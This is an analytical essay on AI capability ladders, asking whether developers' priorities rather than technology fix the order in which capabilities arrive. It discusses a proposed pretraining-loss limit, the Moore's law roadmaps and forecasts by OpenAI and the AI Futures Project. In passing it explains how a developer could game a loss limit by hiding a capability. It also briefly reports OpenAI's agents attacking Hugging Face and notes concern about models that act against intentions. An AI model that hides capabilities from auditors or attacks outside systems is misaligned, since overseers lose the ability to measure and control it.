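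Developers could also converge because they hire from the same small group of people. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) suggests that as staff move between a few frontier labs, the labs develop shared habits in design, testing and data collection, and then favour small improvements over new methods that might do worse at first. This could also explain simultaneous invention, since the same people, with the same habits, were choosing what the labs worked on.

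Fletcher and Khan list paths not taken, including smaller, specialised systems that combine several methods, and publicly owned computing power that would make states less dependent on a few companies. They also think that chat made AI seem more general than it was, because people took fluent language as a sign of intelligence. If so, the chatbot's place in the order is partly the result of a decision about products. They offer these ideas as hypotheses. To show that the order could have been different, someone would need evidence that one of the neglected paths would have produced a particular capability sooner, and at a price somebody was willing to pay.

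### Bringing a capability forward on purpose

In *Technocalvinism*, his reply to Mechanize, Drago argues that people can steer which technologies come first. Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is usually called differential technological development. It doesn't require stopping any technology for good, so it can work even if Mechanize is right about what will eventually exist.

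*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research group Forethought, proposes speeding up AI tools that could help humanity survive, such as tools for forecasting, for negotiating and checking agreements, and for safety research. General progress in AI would produce many of these tools anyway, but getting a protective tool a few months sooner could matter a great deal if it then arrived before the danger it was meant to handle.

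A charity or a government could pay for a thousand training tasks and the computing needed to train a model on them, provided a developer agreed to use the tasks. At $2,000 each, near the top of the usual price range, the tasks would cost $2 million. On Mechanize's assumptions about computing costs, training a model on all of them five times would add $2.4 million. The total of $4.4 million is less than half of one per cent of the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year.

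Writing the tasks is likely to be harder than paying for them. A forecasting tool is a reasonable candidate because its forecasts can eventually be checked against events, and developers can also train it on questions whose answers are already known. Safety research is harder because, for instance, it isn't obvious what program could score a model's designs for new AI tests during training. Deliberate reordering will therefore be easiest for tools that developers would find fairly easy to train anyway.

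Governments can also steer developers through what they buy. Fletcher and Khan think public procurement standards could have more influence than almost anything else, because suppliers build what customers will pay for. If a health service bought only systems that keep a full record of their decisions, that feature would be worth developing. Procurement works best for features that suppliers already know how to build.

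### What a limit on pretraining loss would change

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a rule that could shift every major developer's priorities at once. Developers would agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they get better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to reading a model's chain of thought for signs of bad behaviour. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects major new capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

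That point may be close. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 around April 2027. OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a lower loss than Astra.

A loss limit is a poor way to hold back one chosen capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, points out in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The limit could still change the order in which capabilities arrive, because it closes one route to progress and leaves another open.

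凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan, at Anthropic, objects to a limit on pretraining alone partly because he expects it would lead companies to put more into reinforcement learning. He considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Faisal adds that developers could end up with smaller base models and more reinforcement learning.

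In this made-up example, broad scientific judgement takes 6 units of work on pretraining, and long-running agents take 9 units of work on reinforcement learning. A developer does 1 unit of work a month. It normally splits that work evenly between the two capabilities until one is finished, then puts all of it into the other. Under the limit, the developer can't train a better base model but can still do the research for one. The example leaves out the time needed for the training run itself.

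| Rule and response | Scientific judgement arrives | Long-running agents arrive |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Month 12 | Month 15 |
| 8-month limit, all work moves to reinforcement learning | Month 15 | Month 10 |
| 8-month limit, pretraining research continues | Month 12 | Month 15 |
| 20-month limit, pretraining research continues | Month 20 | Month 15 |

An 8-month limit reverses the order if the developer responds as Kaplan fears, but not if it keeps up its pretraining research and saves the results. A long limit reverses the order in either case.

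All this assumes that agents can keep improving on the existing base models. If they need better ones, the limit will delay agents too, and may not change the order in which capabilities arrive. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say it is unclear whether, and by how much, base models need to improve. They find it plausible that today's are already good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. OpenAI's experience from GPT-4o to o3 also suggests that capability can rise a long way with almost no change in pre-training loss. A strict limit would test whether agents need better base models, but the test would be large and expensive.

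Competition could undo the limit, partly because of the research that developers save up. Larsen and colleagues warn that rivals could steal that research, or that a company could break the agreement and catch up very quickly. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that developers would use the waiting time to find better ways to train. The longer the limit lasts, the more a company has to gain by being the first to abandon it.

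A developer could also make its model's loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, whose measured loss would be infinite. More subtly, a developer could train a model with a loss of 0.69 to give a probability of one in a trillion to certain tokens that make up 0.3% of the test text. Each of those tokens would then have a loss of 27.6, raising the average to about 0.77. The model would look slightly worse than GPT-6.2 Astra, although it would be as good as ever at anything that doesn't involve those tokens. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and try to recover the hidden ability through further training.

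Companies must also agree on a unit for measuring loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. A limit that ignored this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to the threshold than they are. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for and that they weren't making a specific proposal. The adjustment is probably easy, since companies can divide the total loss by the number of characters, but each company will still prefer the version of the limit that restricts it least.

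Earlier rules based on the size of training runs had a similar weakness. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below that threshold.

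Kaplan would rather track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit on overall capability gives a developer no reason to prefer reinforcement learning to pretraining, so it would affect when capabilities arrive more than the order they arrive in. It could still favour some capabilities over others, because a developer held to a maximum score on a set of benchmarks has good reason to work on skills the benchmarks leave out.

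Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit despite its faults, because it would gain some time and companies could improve it later. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. In the example above, this restriction would stop the developer from saving up progress during the 8-month limit and give it an even stronger reason to build agents first.

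## What can a capability ladder predict if its order was chosen?

A capability ladder can predict which rungs developers will reach, in what order, and when. If developers' priorities shaped the order, the predicted order is the most likely of these to be wrong. Where a later rung doesn't depend on an earlier one, a change in spending can reverse them, and a forecast that assumed the technology set their order will fail.

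Predicted dates are unreliable whatever explains the ladder's order, because even a strict dependency fixes only which capability comes first, and the time each one takes still depends on effort. In the earlier invented example with independent capabilities, cutting reasoning's share of the budget from 50% to 10% delayed its arrival from month 12 to month 60.

The prediction that developers will reach a rung at all holds up best, because somebody will probably fund it eventually if it is feasible and valuable. But a prediction with no deadline is hard to prove wrong, so this is also the least useful of the three.

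Some capability ladders have an order that can't be wrong. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) lists the gaps between an AI that does well on a set of AI research engineering tasks and a "superhuman coder". Most of its milestones repeat the previous one and add a difficulty, such as working without ready-made tests and then handling several connected projects at once. An AI that passes a later milestone has by definition passed the earlier ones, so only the dates are a forecast, and they are very uncertain. Lifland's median for learning to work without ready-made tests was 6 months of progress at the 2024 rate, with an 80% interval from under 1 month to 45 months.

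### The ladder as a plan

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true partly because people act on it. Suppose a company announces that B will follow A, puts its researchers on A, and starts work on B only when A is finished. B will then follow A even if it could have come first, so the forecast's success is poor evidence that the order was necessary. Sarma and colleagues call this problem reflexivity and list it among the limits of AI forecasting.

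The best-documented case is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that he revised this to every two years in 1975, and that engineers then faced pressure to deliver whatever would keep the industry on schedule.

Intel needed other companies to develop the materials and manufacturing equipment for smaller components. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), that is why Moore and his closest associates promoted Moore's law throughout the industry and set up its national and international technology roadmaps. A roadmap gives each supplier a target date. An equipment maker that expects every chip company to need a new machine in two years has good reason to have one ready, and once the machines exist, the chip companies can keep to the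 schedule.

Historians differ over how deliberate this was. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* describes the law as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) describes it as a prediction that became a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore's own account is closer to Mollick's. He said he grew more relaxed about the term "Moore's law" as the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

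IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* argues that nothing about the law was inevitable. Still, the industry couldn't have picked just any rate. A roadmap that called for doubling transistor counts every month would have failed no matter how many suppliers believed in it.

The industry did run into such a limit. For decades, engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without the chip using more power for its size, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, dates its end to between 2005 and 2010, when too much current leaked through the tiny transistors. No roadmap could restore Dennard scaling. The last international roadmap based its research plan on what applications such as smartphones and AI would need, and no longer centred it on Moore's law.

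Roadmaps could also miss developments that were possible. *Looking to the Future*, an article about that last roadmap, compares earlier predictions with the chips of 2016. The predictions had slightly underestimated how fast the manufacturing process would improve and had not included the move of memory controllers and other parts onto the processor itself.

The parallel with AI is imperfect because Moore's law set the pace for one quantity, whereas OpenAI's ladder puts different abilities in order. OpenAI also wrote its ladder for its own staff rather than for a whole chain of suppliers. So the chip industry shows that a plan can be self-fulfilling, but not that OpenAI's was. The limit on what a plan can achieve applies to AI more directly. OpenAI wanted general computer-using agents in 2016, but no commitment to that goal could make up for the lack of a good base model.

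### How much a correct order tells us

A small calculation shows how little a forecaster learns when a ladder gets the order right. All its inputs are invented. A ladder puts rung A before rung B, and the forecaster gives even odds that B needs A. If it does, A is certain to come first. If it doesn't, A comes first with probability 0.7 under present priorities. The chance that the ladder's order holds is

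0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85

Now suppose A does arrive first. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B needed A becomes

0.5 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.59

The ladder made a correct prediction, but belief in dependency rose only from 0.50 to 0.59. A was likely to come first anyway.

If funding moves to B, the 0.7 might fall to 0.2. The order then holds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, so a forecaster who still used the earlier 0.85 would be overconfident by 0.25. The table also includes a company that follows its own ladder closely, so that A comes first with probability 0.95 even if B doesn't need A.

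| Where the money goes | Chance that the order holds | Belief in dependency if A comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Company follows the ladder closely | 0.975 | 0.51 |
| Present priorities | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Funding moves to B | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The company in the first row has the best forecasting record, but we learn almost nothing about the technology from its success. The most informative result is for A to arrive first even after funding has shifted toward B. If B comes first in any row, a strict dependency is ruled out, although a partial one is still possible.

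Even odds are reasonable for a disputed link, such as the one between reasoning models and dependable agents. They are far too low for the claim that a good base model has to come first, which is the best-supported part of the order. If that claim starts at a probability of 0.95, shifting the funding lowers the chance that the order holds only from 0.985 to 0.96.

### Conditional forecasts and early signs

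Forecasters who use a ladder should therefore state the priorities they assume. In the example, they would write: "If developers keep their present priorities, A will come before B with probability 0.85. If most of the money moves to B, the probability is 0.60." To get a single number, they also have to estimate the chance of such a move. If that chance is 20%, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.80.

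Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a related reason. A government told only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether its own actions would change that chance. They suggest asking how the path of AI would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. They would also decide in advance which developments should make planners revise their assumptions. For instance, planners who expect slow progress should do so if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

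The condition is useful only if outsiders can tell when it no longer holds. Total investment is the easiest sign to observe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety, note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investments, expecting computing power to stay important. But a company can use the same data centre to train a model for mathematics or for office work, so total spending is a better guide to when capabilities will arrive than to the order in which they will arrive.

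How a company divides its computing power is more revealing, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes rare data on this. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking skills. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

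Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. An outsider watching the total would have seen almost no change, although Astra-class models had lost more than half of their allocation. The shift also took only about a week, so even a good view of computing budgets may give little warning.

Other signs come earlier but are harder to read:

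- Hiring can give years of notice, as OpenAI's competition maths team did before o1-preview. But a team's name is a poor guide to what it will produce first, since the company's "Agents" team helped to build that reasoning model.
- Purchases of training environments are more specific. A copy of an office program is mainly useful for training office agents, unless the skill spreads as widely as Amodei hopes. Most contracts are private, though, and outsiders usually hear of them through leaks and interviews.
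- Announced targets are public and have been fairly reliable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who had assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have done pretty well.

We would expect Todd's result if the plan explanation is right, because company leaders can direct money towards what they have announced. Their forecasts may be less accurate for capabilities they don't intend to fund.

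### OpenAI's automated AI researcher

OpenAI has published its own short ladder for AI research. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported that Altman expected an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, followed by a fully automated researcher, which OpenAI dates to March 2028. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review report that the company had refocused its entire research operation on this goal. If so, OpenAI chose the two rungs and then moved its resources to reach them.

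On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target, an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI both chose the target and decided what would count as reaching it. The definition also looks easier to meet than some people had expected. Six months earlier, AI Productivity had described the target as a system that could run experiments autonomously and make small discoveries.

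OpenAI's evidence shows heavy use of agents more clearly than it shows that agents can work independently. The earlier figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday measures how much work OpenAI's researchers hand over. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out, it doesn't measure how many researchers the agents could replace. Over the six months OpenAI examined, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and those tasks are much shorter than a few days.

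The second rung, an automated researcher, is a bigger step. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. OpenAI's agents were doing very little of this work in August 2026, when high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text they produced. That measure may understate their part in planning, since a good decision stated in one sentence can take thousands of lines of code to carry out. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards the 2028 date, which is 15 months away.

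So far, OpenAI has met its first deadline by its own definition. This is decent evidence that it can forecast its own work, but no evidence that capabilities arrive in a natural order. A system that can choose and answer its own research questions can presumably also answer well-defined questions from someone else, so the intern could hardly have arrived after such a system.

The company's older, five-level ladder fits events less neatly. By September 2026 AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which ought to count as innovation, the fourth level. If the third level requires agents that can work for several days without help, the fourth may have arrived before it. But this compares a model's best result with its everyday reliability, and using a single threshold for both levels might restore the order.

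### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more detailed ladder, and its best-known scenario states the priorities behind it. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional company called OpenBrain "focuses on AIs that can speed up AI research". A note gives three reasons why OpenBrain's model is so good at this: the company made it a priority, its own code was excellent training data, and coding gives easy feedback. The first reason concerns priorities, while the other two explain why coding was easy to improve.

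AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* sets out the rungs:

1. A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
2. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole of an AI researcher's job.
3. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human ones.
4. Artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

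The first three rungs are all about AI research, so a company that put its effort elsewhere might get superhuman ability in some other job first. FutureSearch (2025), whose forecasters contributed to the original timelines, objected that commercial success might matter more to the labs than the race to AGI. OpenAI's behaviour since then supports Kokotajlo and colleagues on this point, at least for one company.

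The AI 2027 scenario has been better on direction than on dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after its publication in April 2025. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029.

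A single figure for pace makes sense only if events are following the scenario's path. By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90% and judged the chapter on coding automation in early 2026 very accurate. The next chapter, in which China's government begins to merge the country's AI projects, appeared to be wrong.

The group's own dates have moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

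The largest change came in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this as evidence that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, about five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4%. All of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By contrast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), written in February with deliberately conservative assumptions, put near-complete automation of AI research in late 2032.

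These revisions mostly concern dates. The order has been tested less, and one part of it may be wrong. In the December model, AI automates coding first and then develops superhuman research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. In the August update, Brendan Halstead mentioned preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Companies had not fully automated coding by then, so taste may reach expert level first, although choosing well among checkable experiments is only part of a researcher's judgement.

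The AI Futures Project has also become clearer about the conditions behind its forecasts. Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 forecast assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, but the group admitted in August 2026 that it had not been very clear about this assumption since then. Some of its forecasters had assumed that AI would develop as fast as technically possible, while its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Its forecasts now explicitly assume the fastest feasible progress. It would help if they also stated the assumption that companies keep putting AI research first, since companies could also pursue a different goal at full speed.

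Developers have begun to test the condition, though only slightly. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Kahn reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. If they do, the 2027 dates will no longer apply, but that wouldn't be a failure of the model.

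### Are ladders still useful?

A defender of ladders can accept that priorities set the order and still expect the order to hold. Forecasters only need to predict what companies will want, and the incentives have been fairly stable. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. If every leading company believes that automating AI research will put it ahead, a forecaster can reasonably assume that they will all keep funding it.

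This is a good defence for the next year or two, but it gets weaker further up a ladder. The same employees want the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, which would change the incentives. A serious accident or a fall in investment could change them too. The forecast then depends on politics and markets, where AI researchers have no special expertise.

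The steps of a ladder can also be useful categories even if their order turns out to be wrong. OpenAI's report on its own researchers uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six kinds: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind between January and August 2026, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. OpenAI could measure this growth without knowing whether an agent must learn to build before it can decide what to work on.

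OpenAI's five levels could work the same way if analysts recorded a system's performance on each level separately. They would then record the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a good chatbot and a weak agent that Anthropic didn't present as a reasoning model. If they treated the levels as a fixed order, they would have to place it either on the first level, ignoring its computer use, or on the third, implying that it had passed the second.
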